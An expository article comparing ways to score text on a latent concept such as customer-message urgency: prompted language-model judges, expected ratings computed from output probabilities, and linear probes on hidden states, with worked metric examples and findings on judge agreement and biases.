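# Scoring text on a latent concept: linear probes on hidden states compared with prompted language-model judges

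## Scoring text for a concept, and checking the scores

Concept scoring means giving a text a number for how much it has of a property that people must judge rather than count, such as coherence or the environmental content of a company's annual report. Researchers call such a property a latent concept. For decades, human raters scored texts using written instructions. Since about 2023, large language models have done a growing share of the work because they cost less and are faster.

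Researchers can use a language model to score text in three ways. The first is to prompt the model as a judge, giving it the text and instructions and having it write a grade. The second, which requires access to the model's output probabilities, is to calculate a score from the probabilities of the possible grades, regardless of which grade the model writes. The third is to leave the model unchanged and train a linear probe, a small classifier, on its hidden states, which are the numbers it computes as it processes the text.

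A software company could use any of these methods to score its customer messages for urgency, from 1 (can wait) to 5 (act now). Keywords would work poorly. "Nobody has been able to pay in our shop since nine" should score 5, although it contains no word for urgency, and "URGENT!!! Does the logo come in blue?" should score only 1 or 2.

### Where each method takes its score

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers, each of which recomputes every token's list and mixes in information from the tokens before it. The list at the end of a message can therefore reflect the whole message. A token's list after a given layer is called a hidden state. In an example from Bau Lab's *Tutorial* on probing, it holds 768 numbers; large models use several thousand. After the last layer,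 the model converts the final token's hidden state into a probability for every token that could come next. To write text, the software uses these probabilities to pick a token, appends it and runs the model again.

Suppose the company's prompt contains a message and an instruction to reply with one number from 1 to 5. The model might give a probability of 0.50 to "4", 0.30 to "3", 0.15 to "5" and 0.05 to "2". A prompted judge would most likely write "4". The expected rating, which weights each grade by its probability, is 3.75. A linear probe computes its score earlier, from one hidden state, so the model doesn't have to produce an answer. The probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight, then adds up the results and a constant b. Bau Lab writes this as ŷ = Wh + b.

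A single pass over one prompt can produce two of these scores. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) asked four small open models whether a medical answer was correct, yes or no. They trained a probe on the hidden state at the last token of the question. They also computed a yes-probability from the model's next-token probabilities at the end of the same prompt, dividing the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". If one score is better than the other, the cause is either the model's processing between the probed layer and its output or the labelled examples, which only the probe received.

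### What the score is compared with

Nobody can look up the true urgency of a message, so any check on the scores has to use human or model judgements as the reference. Most studies average several human ratings or take the majority label. Cheaper studies use ratings from a stronger model.

A reference label made from several human ratings can be misleading. Two ratings of 1 and two of 5 average to a 3 that no rater gave. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared automatic graders on nine sets of human judgements, including learner essays with two ratings each. The average fell halfway between two levels for 46.8% of the essay labels. One grader seemed to mark 0.46 levels too low when they rounded the halves up, but was level with the raters when they rounded down. A majority label doesn't show how the other raters were divided. Li, Yu and Li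 (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, give the example of raters who split 60, 30 and 10 percent over three labels. Measured against the majority label, a scorer that picks the 30 percent answer is as wrong as one that picks the 10 percent answer.

The average of several raters is also easier to match than a single rater, because individual quirks cancel out. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026), five models and three people graded answers in eight Indian languages. On task quality, the models' scores correlated at 0.42 with individual raters and at 0.52 with the three-rater average. Two human raters' scores correlated at 0.47 with each other. The models therefore fall below human agreement when compared with individual raters, but above it when compared with the average.

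When the reference is a stronger model, high agreement shows that a scorer reproduces that model's scores, but not that people would agree with them, because language models tend to make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch collected the most confident errors of Jev, a classifier-like model that returns only probabilities, and found that three language-model judges from other companies repeated Jev's wrong answer in 96% of their verdicts. Independent errors would have produced about 50%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when the judge would have given the same answer, which makes models weaker than the judge look better than they are.

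Adding more judges helps less than you might expect. On three language-inference tasks, Li and colleagues found that the spread of labels from 32 model judges matched the human spread only about as closely as two to four human labels would.

The size of the gap depends on the concept. On linguistic acceptability, Mukherjee and colleagues found that models agreed with one another as much as people did (0.36 in both cases), but agreed with people at only 0.21. On task quality, which has requirements one can check, agreement between models and people was 88% of that among people. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, reports more favourable results still. Its judges also agreed more with each other (0.83) than with individual people (0.65), but *M-GATE* considers the panel average a reliable stand-in for the human consensus because it was only 0.21 points lower on average. Urgency is one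 of the more subjective concepts. If the stronger model mistakes capital letters for urgency, a scorer that copies the mistake will pass the check, and only human ratings would expose it.

### Measures of agreement

Five messages are enough to show how the common measures work. The two scorers in the table return a number between 0 and 1.

| Message | Human rating | Scorer A | Scorer B |
|---|---|---|---|
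| A dark mode would be nice some day | 1 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Where do I change my billing address? | 2 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| My invoice is wrong, please fix it this week | 3 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Two of my colleagues cannot log in | 4 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Our shop is down and nobody can pay | 5 | 0.90 | 0.45 |

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs that a scorer puts in the same order as the human ratings. Five messages form ten pairs. Scorer A gets one pair wrong by placing the billing question above the wrong invoice, so its pairwise accuracy is 0.90. Scorer B gets all ten right, so its pairwise accuracy is 1.00.

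Spearman correlation compares ranks. Without ties it equals 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of messages and d is the difference between a message's two ranks. Scorer A places two messages one rank off, so its correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.90. This equals its pairwise accuracy only by coincidence. A fully reversed order would have a pairwise accuracy of 0 and a Spearman correlation of −1.

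Pearson correlation uses the scores themselves and measures how closely they and the human ratings follow a straight line. Scorer A gets 0.80 because its scores cluster near zero and then jump to 0.90. Scorer B gets 0.95, even though it puts the messages in perfect order. Adding a constant to every score leaves Pearson unchanged, so a judge that marks every message one level too low can still reach 1.0. The mean absolute error (the average distance from the human rating) and the signed bias (the average of the judge's score minus the human rating) show this error.

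The remaining measures require a yes-or-no label, so suppose the company counts a message as urgent if its human rating is 3 or more. AUC, also written AUROC, is the probability that a randomly drawn urgent message scores higher than a randomly drawn non-urgent one; 0.5 is chance. The example has six pairs of one urgent and one non-urgent message. Scorer A orders five of them correctly (0.83), and Scorer B orders all six correctly (1.0).

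Accuracy depends on the threshold the company chooses. At a threshold of 0.5, Scorer A flags only the message about the shop that is down, so it classifies three of the five messages correctly. Its precision, the share of flagged messages that are urgent, is 1. Its recall, the share of urgent messages that it flags, is one third. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which here is 0.50.

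Scorer B ranks the messages perfectly but does worse because none of its scores reaches the 0.5 cut-off. It flags nothing, so its accuracy is 40% and its F1 is 0. Flagging every message would have given 60% accuracy. If the company lowers the cut-off to 0.07, accuracy rises to 100% and F1 to 1.

Real scorers show the same fault. On the learner essays, Rao and Callison-Burch found that Jev's grade exactly matched the human grade only 13.4% of the time. When they raised all of Jev's grades by one level, the match rate rose to 50.4%, close to the 51.4% between the two human raters. They chose the shift using the same essays they tested it on, so the gain is somewhat inflated. But even before the shift, Jev ranked the essays reasonably well. Its Spearman correlation with the raters' average was 0.48, the same as between two individual raters.

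A cut-off that works for one kind of text may also fail for another. Mishra and colleagues rewrote medical exam answers in several styles and looked for the best cut-off on the scores of a probe on Meta's open model Llama-3-8B. The best cut-off was 0.64 for textbook prose, 0.97 for patients' language, 1.00 for clinical notes and 0.04 for colloquial writing. The AUC fell from 0.81 on textbook prose to between 0.68 and 0.73 on the other styles, which is still well above chance. A company that only wants to sort its queue can therefore use the ranking alone, but one that wakes an engineer for every urgent message also needs a cut-off, and has to set it on labelled messages of the kind it receives.

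Accuracy can also mislead when one label dominates. On a set of chatbot replies in the study by Rao and Callison-Burch, guessing the same grade every time matched 60% of the human grades, more than any of the three language-model judges did. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) defines it as (Po − Pe)/(1 − Pe), where Po is the observed agreement and Pe is the agreement expected by chance. If a judge and a rater each call 10% of messages urgent, they would agree on 82% by chance, so an observed agreement of 90% gives a kappa of only 0.44.

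### Stability and accuracy

A scorer is stable if it gives the same text the same score when someone reruns it, rewords the prompt or changes the answer format. It is accurate if its scores agree with the reference. A scorer can be perfectly stable and still be useless, for example if it gives every message a 3.

Repeating a judge's run is a poor test of whether its scores are right. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two open models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, grade 300 short answers from 0 to 100, three times each. LLaMA gave the same score all three times on 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen did so on 92.3%. But their scores had Pearson correlations of only 0.28 and 0.34 with the average of nine human raters, and LLaMA's were on average 23 points too high. Disagreement among the raters cannot explain the low correlations, because any two raters correlated at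 0.97 on average. Both judges are small and old by current standards, and a very weak model wrote the answers, so the gap between consistency and agreement with humans may differ in size for better judges.

Agreement between different judges is no substitute either. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three model judges graded how comprehensive legal analyses were, and agreed with one another far more than three human annotators did (Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement, was 0.41 for the models and 0.09 for the humans). Yet each judge's grades correlated only weakly with the human average. This may be partly because the humans agreed so little that there was hardly a consensus to match.

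Instability reduces accuracy, because if a message gets a 2 in one run and a 4 in the next, at least one of the scores is wrong. Averaging over additional runs reduces that kind of error, but it doesn't correct a judge that is wrong in the same direction every time.

### High correlation, wrong choice

A scorer's results can correlate well with people's ratings overall even when it picks the wrong text from each group. Suppose the company has one inbox for feature requests and one for outages, and answers the most urgent message in each inbox first. People rate the urgency of the two feature requests 1 and 2, and of the two outage reports 4 and 5. A scorer gives the same messages 2, 1, 5 and 4. The Pearson correlation over all four messages is 0.80 because the scorer rates both outage reports above both feature requests, but it picks the wrong message in each inbox.

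*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) measured this effect in best-of-N selection, where a system generates several answers to a prompt and keeps the one a judge scores highest. The study used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, with four answers to each prompt. An August 2025 version of GPT-5 graded every answer from 0 to 100. Landesberg used a quality score stored with the dataset as the reference, treating it as a proxy for true quality.

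Over all answers, the judge's scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference. Selection compares answers to the same prompt, so Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average from its scores and correlated what was left. This within-prompt correlation was 0.27 (in the two inboxes it would be −1). Choosing the answer the judge scored highest captured only 21% of the improvement that a perfect choice would bring over a random one. Most of the overall correlation came from differences between prompts, which accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% in the reference. The judge also used only about 20 distinct values, so two answers to the same prompt tied 67% of the time.

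The choice of test answers can make a judge look better than it is at telling similar answers apart. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad answer to each prompt, the overall correlation rose to 0.82, though the judge had not improved at this task. Rescaling the scores can correct a misplaced threshold but not a wrong ranking. Across five judges, it raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average and left the quality of the choices practically unchanged.

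Stronger judges did better on both measures. GPT-5.2 reached 0.87 overall and 0.70 within prompts, and captured 69% of the possible improvement. Llama-3.3-70B reached 0.31 overall and 0.23 within prompts, and captured 19%. The overall figure was higher than the within-prompt figure for all five judges.

Asking the judge to compare two answers directly, instead of grading each alone, helped it choose between two answers but not among four. On 7,000 pairs, direct comparison cut ties from 60% to 4% and raised the captured improvement from 21% to 61%, although 500 of those pairs were trivially easy. When the judge had to find the best of four answers by comparing every pair, GPT-4.1-mini captured 12%, against 26% with separate grades, and GPT-5 captured 69%, against 80%. These four-answer tests covered only 100 and 40 prompts, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the results are reason enough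 for the company to test a scorer on the choice it will actually make, inbox by inbox.

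## The case for asking a model to grade the text

A company that wants urgency scores can define urgency in a prompt, send it to a language model with each message, and have scores the same day. It needs no labelled messages, because the model has learned from its training text how people use the word. The company can choose any model, including closed ones whose providers reveal little besides the written answer. If it later decides that a threat to cancel also counts as urgent, it changes one sentence of the prompt, whereas a probe would need new labels and retraining. The model can also write a reason for its grade, such as "the customer cannot take payments", which an employee can check against the message. The stated reason may not be what produced the grade, but it makes many mistakes easy to spot.

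### The parts of a judging prompt

Some prompts are very short. One that Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, tested asks for a sentence's sentiment from 1 to 7, explains what 1, 4 and 7 mean, and fixes the output format. A fuller prompt for the software company might read:

> Urgency means how much harm the customer will suffer if nobody acts today. Ignore capital letters and exclamation marks.
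>
> 1 = the message can wait for weeks. 5 = the customer cannot do business until someone acts.
>
> Example: "Where do I change my billing address?" Score: 2
>
> Message: (the customer's message)
>
> First explain in two sentences how long the message can wait. Then write {"score": a whole number from 1 to 5}.

The prompt opens with a definition of the concept and the criteria for judging it. Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured how much such criteria help. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama-3.1-70B grade chatbot answers from 1 to 5, using a prompt with criteria and a reference answer that deserved a 5. GPT-4o's grades correlated at 0.67 with human grades. The correlation fell to 0.64 without the reference answer, 0.59 without the criteria and 0.49 without either. Removing both lowered Llama's correlation further, from 0.64 to 0.35.

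The anchors come next and describe what particular grades mean. Criteria and anchors together form a rubric. Yamauchi and colleagues found that describing only grades 1 and 5 worked at least as well as describing all five. The choice of scale also affects accuracy. Vaugrante and Hagendorff converted all grades to a 1–7 scale before comparing errors. The average error was 0.44 points when judges had used 0–1 or 0–100, and 0.55 when they had used 1–7 or −3 to 3. On the −3 to 3 scale, judges rated toxicity 0.31 points too high on average, probably because a zero in the middle suggests "neutral".

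Examples show the judge how to apply the definition. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) scored political texts for three concepts and compared the results with human judgements. For fear of immigration, adding five random examples raised the Spearman correlation from 0.63 to 0.81 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.81 to 0.87 for the ten times larger Qwen2.5-72B. For the negativity of campaign advertisements, the two models started at 0.85 and 0.91 and gained at most 0.02. The models' scores were expected ratings, so the gains for written grades may differ.

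The prompt puts the explanation before the grade because a model writes one token at a time, and an explanation that follows the grade can't affect it. With good criteria, the explanation may add little. In the tests by Yamauchi and colleagues, GPT-4o did equally well with and without it when the prompt was complete. When they removed the criteria and the reference answer, explaining first raised the correlation from 0.42 to 0.49. A program then reads the number from the fixed format and discards the rest.

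A rubric lists the criteria but doesn't settle how much each one counts. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 models compare 50,013 pairs of chatbot answers, both overall and on 87 attributes such as clarity and level of detail. After the study excluded two judges with severe position bias, judges that picked different winners still agreed on about 86% of the attribute comparisons, so they differed mostly in how they weighted the attributes. Learning the weights from labelled pairs raised agreement with the reference labels on new pairs from 66.5% to 72.0%. For three of four judges, listing the six most important attributes in the prompt worked less well than weighting the same six, and for the fourth it worked about equally well. A company that cares about both harm and deadlines could therefore ask for a grade on each and fit the weights itself, though it would need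 labels. On three datasets, the gains levelled off after 128 to 256 labels.

### Comparing two texts at a time

People often find it easier to say which of two messages is more urgent than to decide whether one deserves a 3 or a 4. With a pairwise prompt, the judge makes the same kind of comparison. Because a judge may favour a message for its position, the software runs the prompt in both orders and averages the results. If a judge gives a probability of 0.90 that the outage report is more urgent than the login problem when the outage report comes first, and 0.60 when it comes second, the average is 0.75.

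The Bradley–Terry model, from 1952, turns such comparisons into a scale. It gives each text i a score z so that the probability that i beats j is e^z_i / (e^z_i + e^z_j). Only the difference between two scores matters. Equal scores mean a probability of 0.50, and a difference of 1.10 means 0.75. Here is an example with three messages:

| Pair | Judge's average probability | Probability from the fitted scores |
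|---|---|---|
| Outage beats login problem | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Login problem beats wrong invoice | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Outage beats wrong invoice | 0.80 | 0.86 |

The judge's first two answers correspond to odds of 3 to 1 and 4 to 1. Under the model, the odds for the third pair should be 12 to 1, a probability of 0.92, but the judge gave only 0.80. No three scores reproduce all three answers, so the software finds the scores that make the answers most likely (maximum likelihood). They are 1.83 for the outage, 1.04 for the login problem and 0 for the invoice.

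The scale's zero point is arbitrary because, as *Allocate Marginal Reviews to Borderline Papers Using LLM Comparative Ranking* (2026) notes, adding a constant to every score changes nothing. To set a cut-off, the company therefore has to place a few messages of known urgency on the same scale. If the judge can also answer "tie", the software can count a tie as one win for each side, as Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026) did in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*. A thousand messages form 499,500 pairs, but the judge doesn't need to compare every pair. In the datasets that Licht and colleagues used, people compared each text with about 20 to 40 others on average.

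Comparisons tend to give more reliable scales than direct grades when people do the rating, but the advantage is smaller for models. Licht and colleagues found that comparisons beat written grades, but that expected ratings did as well as comparisons or better. With five examples, Qwen2.5-72B reached 0.92 on campaign advertisements with expected ratings and 0.87 with comparisons. On grandstanding in congressional hearings, it reached 0.66 and 0.56. Ocampo and colleagues had 12 open models repeat 13,952 human comparisons of arguments, and the best model's agreement with the human labels reached a kappa of only 0.49. Each pair had been labelled by a single crowdworker, so the labels can't show how often two people would have agreed.

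### How closely judges agree with people

Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested ten recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, with three prompts and four scales each. The models rated about 500 short sentences for sentiment and about 500 for toxicity, and the study compared their ratings with the average of 10 or 15 human ratings. On a scale of 1 to 7, the models were off by an average of 0.37 points for sentiment and 0.61 for toxicity. Two widely used sentiment programs were off by 1.18 and 1.46, and two toxicity classifiers by 0.97 and 1.31. The most detailed prompt, with anchors for every grade and more examples, cut the toxicity error from 0.68 to 0.50 but barely changed the sentiment error. Another model wrote the sentences to cover a range of levels, so real messages may be harder to grade.

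Errors of this kind are easier to interpret when compared with how much people disagree. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) had three experts, three models and a group of crowdworkers rate 200 conversations in which one person describes a problem and another offers support. They rated 21 aspects of empathy, such as whether the supporter gave unsolicited advice. The median weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.58 between two experts and 0.60 between Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and the experts. The model was more reliable than the crowdworkers, and its agreement with the experts tended to be lower on the aspects where the experts agreed less with each other. However, the model was compared with the median of the three experts, which is easier to match than a single expert, so its slightly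 higher kappa doesn't show that it is more reliable than an expert.

Two other studies compare the judge with individual people, which is fairer. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six annotators and a judge decided whether chatbot replies broke a given rule. The judge's kappa with individual annotators was 0.71, and the annotators' kappa with each other was 0.76. In *Judge's Verdict*, 54 models and three experts per item compared 1,994 answers with correct ones. The experts' kappa with each other was 0.80, and 27 of the models came close to that level or slightly exceeded it. However, whether an answer matches a correct one is easier to define than urgency.

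Licht and colleagues had two human scales, one from crowdworkers' comparisons and one from experts' direct ratings. For fear of immigration, the two scales correlated at 0.77. Qwen2.5-72B's scores correlated at 0.85 with the crowdworkers' scale but only 0.72 with the experts', so how well the model does depends on which group the company wants to match.

In other studies, judges agreed with people much less. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), the majority vote of three judges matched the experts' preferred answer 69% of the time, a kappa of 0.30. When the experts considered a rubric item met, the judges agreed in only 22 to 49% of cases. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), the correlation between judges' and people's ratings ranged from 0.14 for how deferential a chatbot's reply was to 0.60 for how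 guarded it was.

Labelled examples can improve a prompt. In *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?*, Ke, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected five human labels per item on seven annotation tasks with text or images, and counted an answer as correct if at least two people had given it. A plain prompt scored 59.9%. Using three model annotators and a fourth model to settle disagreements raised this to 65.4%. When software also rewrote the prompts based on errors on 200 labelled items per task, and added relevant examples and rules, the score rose to 74.7%, compared with 88.9% for people.

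Tuning can also overfit. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (2026) tuned a prompt with DeepSeek on 540 labelled items and tested it on 108 new ones. DeepSeek's weighted kappa fell from 0.56 to 0.35, while another model, Kimi, stayed at 0.71 with the same prompt.

A model judge can score text without labels, but people need some labels to measure how well it works. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a statistical test that uses a modest labelled sample to decide whether a model can replace human annotators. Vaugrante and Hagendorff cite a survey of language-generation research in which fewer than 8% of the studies that used a model judge validated it against human judgments.

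### Known faults and their remedies

**Position.** Some judges favour the first or second text regardless of content. On a set of summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) found that Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's small model, changed its verdict on 908 pairs when the order was swapped. On 794 of those, it chose whichever text came second. DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed its verdict on only 142 pairs. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, found almost no position bias in five judges, but the test used two identical answers and allowed a tie, which may have made the right verdict obvious. The usual remedy is to run both orders. A judge that grades one text at a time may still favour a grade because of its place in the list of grades. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) proposes running the prompt several times, reordering the grades so that each appears equally often in each place.

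To test for length bias, Soumik also gave the judges pairs in which one answer was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. It ranged from +0.44 for Llama-3.3-70B to −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4, which slightly preferred the short version. Telling every judge to prefer short texts could therefore make some of them worse. When the shorter answer was incomplete, all five judges preferred the complete one at least 88% of the time.

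Formatting had a larger effect. Four of the five judges strongly preferred text with headings, bullet points and bold type to the same content without them, with bias scores from 0.40 to 0.76. On a sample of 30 pairs, those four chose the formatted version 73 to 97% of the time, while two human annotators chose it 57% of the time. A company could strip the formatting before judging, but none of the nine strategies Soumik compared does this.

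Judges may also favour text from their own model family. A higher grade may reflect better text, so researchers have to control for quality before attributing it to bias, as *Who Judges Matters* (2026) stresses. The remedy is a judge from another family or a mixed panel. This bias matters less when grading messages that customers wrote themselves.

A model's grades depend on how the prompt is written. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's tests, changing only the scale moved the average toxicity rating by up to 0.93 points out of 7, and changing only the prompt's level of detail moved it by up to 0.71. Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* that a rubric edit can pass a check on one set of texts and still shift the verdicts on another. Averaging grades from different models helps because some tend to grade too high and others too low. Combining three judges built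 on different models cut the average bias by 35% for toxicity and 37% for sentiment, but averaging can't remove errors that the models share.

Soumik measured which remedies raised pairwise judges' agreement with human verdicts on 400 pairs of chatbot answers. The best remedy combined a rubric, step-by-step reasoning and judging each pair in both orders, with a tie recorded when the two runs disagreed. It raised agreement by 11.5 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4 and by 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which reached 71%. Reasoning alone raised Claude's agreement by 7.3 points. Running both orders alone raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 4.7 points, but that gain was not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. For GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the gains were too small to distinguish from chance.

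## The case for scoring from output probabilities

A written grade leaves out the probabilities that the model gave to all the other grades. Supporters of probability-based scoring argue that these also contain information about the text, and that a user can recover it without labels or training. Two customer messages show what is at stake:

| Message | P(3) | P(4) | P(5) | Written grade | Expected rating |
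|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The export button has stopped working | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 4 | 3.70 |
| Two of our card terminals are offline | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 4 | 4.20 |

The judge writes a 4 for both messages, so a queue sorted by written grades cannot rank one above the other. But the second most probable grade is 3 for the message about the export button and 5 for the one about the card terminals, and their expected ratings differ by half a point.

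### Computing the two scores

The expected rating multiplies each allowed rating r by its probability and divides by the total probability of all the ratings:

Expected rating = Σ r · P(r) / Σ P(r)

For the export button, this is 3 × 0.35 + 4 × 0.60 + 5 × 0.05 = 3.70. The division changes nothing here because the three probabilities add up to 1. In practice, some probability goes to tokens that are not ratings, and dividing by the total (renormalising) removes their effect.

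If the prompt asks whether a message is urgent, yes or no, the score is the yes-probability:

Yes-probability = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

A model's vocabulary usually contains several versions of the same word, such as "yes" with and without a space before it, so the software has to add their probabilities before comparing the answers. If the versions of "yes" have probabilities of 0.48 and 0.12 and those of "no" have 0.15 and 0.05, the yes-probability is 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75. Adding can change which answer wins. In an example from *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026), one option has two versions with a probability of 0.25 each, and another has a single version with 0.40. The first option wins with a total of 0.50, but a model that writes its most probable token would write the second.

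Output probabilities are harder to interpret on scales with two-digit scores, because some models split two-digit numbers into two tokens. On a scale from 0 to 24, for example, the token "1" may be a complete answer or the start of "12". Licht and colleagues used a scale from 1 to 9 for this reason.

### Why the average beats the top grade

*G-Eval* (2023) was an early method for grading generated text this way. The model receives a task description and criteria, writes evaluation steps, and fills in a form with a score. The final result is the expected rating, which is the average of the possible scores weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. *G-Eval* agreed with human judgements better than earlier automatic measures did.

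In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) measured how much the averaging helps. They used GPT-4o and three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to judge pairs of chatbot answers in which one answer was known to be better. The models graded the answers separately, graded both in one prompt, or chose between them. The average was more accurate than the most probable judgement in 92 of 120 cases across all models, prompts and types of question. When the models graded answers separately and without giving explanations, the average raised accuracy on the RewardBench dataset from 84.0% to 88.0% for GPT-4o and from 72.2% to 79.3% for Llama-3.1-8B.

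Ties explain most of this gain. GPT-4o's written grades tied on 17% of the pairs, and Wang and colleagues counted a tie as half right. On those pairs, the expected ratings picked the better answer 72% of the time, which accounts for 0.17 × (0.72 − 0.50), or about 3.7 percentage points of the 4-point gain. On the pairs without a tie, the two methods were about equally accurate. GPT-4o's written grades still tied on 20% of the pairs, even with 99 grades instead of 9. The expected rating is therefore most useful to a company that must rank similar messages, and much less useful to one that only sorts them into a few broad groups.

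*JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) proves that the mean rating under the judge's probabilities minimizes expected squared error if the judge is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often people give each rating. For any guess a, the expected squared error is the variance of the ratings plus (mean − a)². For the export button, guessing the mean, 3.70, gives an error equal to the variance, 0.31, while guessing 4 gives 0.31 + 0.09 = 0.40. If the company instead wants to match the human grade exactly as often as possible, it should guess 4, which is right 60% of the time.

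Judges are often poorly calibrated, so the proof does not show how well the average works in practice. In the tests by Liu and colleagues with small open models, expected ratings beat written grades in most runs. They also trained a small network to combine the outputs of six judges into one score. Its average Spearman correlation with human labels was 0.26 using written grades alone, 0.31 using expected ratings alone, and 0.37 using both. Adding further summaries of the distribution, such as its spread, raised the correlation to 0.38, an increase too small to distinguish from chance.

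Probabilities also help with pairwise comparisons. Suppose a judge gives a probability of 0.90 that the outage report is more urgent than the login problem when the report comes first, and 0.30 when it comes second. The two written verdicts cancel out, but the average probability is 0.60, which still favours the outage report. Wang and colleagues tested both methods on RewardBench with Llama-3.1-8B, which often changed its verdict with the order. Combining the written verdicts gave an accuracy of 56.7%, and averaging the probabilities gave 73.1%.

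### Scores that pile up on a few values

Social scientists often need to know how far apart two texts are as well as which ranks higher. Written grades are poorly suited to this because models use only part of the scale. When Licht and colleagues asked Llama-3.3-70B to rate the negativity of campaign advertisements from 1 to 9, it answered 1 or 8 for most of them. Models may favor certain numbers partly because those numbers are more common in their training text. In one large training collection, "25 percent" appears about five times as often as "24 percent" or "26 percent".

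The study used 334 survey answers about immigration, 935 campaign advertisements and 3,499 statements from congressional hearings. For each dataset, people had compared between 6,489 and 38,348 pairs of texts, and a Bradley–Terry model turned their choices into reference scores. Replacing the written grade with the expected rating improved results in almost every setting for the advertisements and the hearings. For the immigration answers, it helped most models order pairs more accurately and make smaller errors.

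Licht and colleagues also fine-tuned models, changing their weights using labelled examples. The table gives Spearman correlations with the reference scores for 100 held-out texts per dataset. The prompt for Qwen2.5-72B included five examples. DeBERTa is a far smaller model, trained on human comparisons.

| Method | Fear of immigration | Negative advertisements | Grandstanding |
|---|---|---|---|
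| Qwen2.5-72B, pairwise comparisons | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, expected rating | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| DeBERTa, 500 labelled pairs | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| DeBERTa, 2,000 labelled pairs | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| DeBERTa, all training pairs | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.78 |

The number of labels the expected rating can replace depends on the concept. For the advertisements, it did as well as training on all 6,760 available pairs. For grandstanding, which is probably a less familiar idea, training on 500 pairs was enough to match it.

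Some of the remaining disagreement may come from the reference scores. Licht and colleagues picked 60 pairs of immigration answers that Qwen's expected ratings and the human scores ranked in opposite orders. Four annotators then judged the pairs without knowing which method had produced which order. They called some pairs ties, and their combined judgement matched the model's order in all but one of the others. Two of the annotators had co-written the study, and the sample contained only extreme cases, so this does not show that the model is generally more accurate than the human scores.

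### Reasoning before the grade

Asking a judge to explain its grade before giving it tends to concentrate its probabilities on one grade. Wang and colleagues found that the average standard deviation of GPT-4o's grades on RewardBench was about 0.8 points on the 1–9 scale without an explanation and 0.3 points with one. Once the model has written "the customer cannot take payments", a grade of 3 becomes very unlikely, even if another plausible explanation would have led to it.

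*G-VEval* (2024), a method for grading image and video captions, defines the full probability of a grade i as Σ P(i | R) · P(R), summed over every explanation R that the model might write. A single run uses only one explanation, so its expected rating is close to the expected rating over all explanations only if the others would have led to nearly the same rating. *G-VEval* found that this held for its captions, but a user has to check it for each new task by running the judge several times.

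In tests by Wang and colleagues, models giving grades were more accurate without explanations in 30 of 40 cases. For answers graded separately on RewardBench, leaving out the explanation raised the accuracy of expected ratings by an average of 6.5 percentage points, but that of written grades by only 1.4. Small models choosing between two answers were an exception. The accuracy of Prometheus-2-7B, a model trained for judging, fell from 75.4% to 33.4% on MT-Bench when it could not explain its choice first.

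These results are compatible with Soumik's finding that reasoning improved Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with people, because Soumik tested written verdicts on pairs. Wang and colleagues tried only one short style of explanation for each type of prompt. Still, a company that plans to use expected ratings should test a prompt that doesn't ask for an explanation before paying to generate explanations.

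### Combining the layers

The usual expected rating depends only on the model's last layer. Lai, Zheng and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond the Surface* that ratings computed from an earlier layer often agree better with people's ratings. In Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which have 32 layers, agreement was highest at roughly layers 20 to 30 and fell in the final layers. They suggest that the last layer specialises in predicting the next token and loses some finer distinctions.

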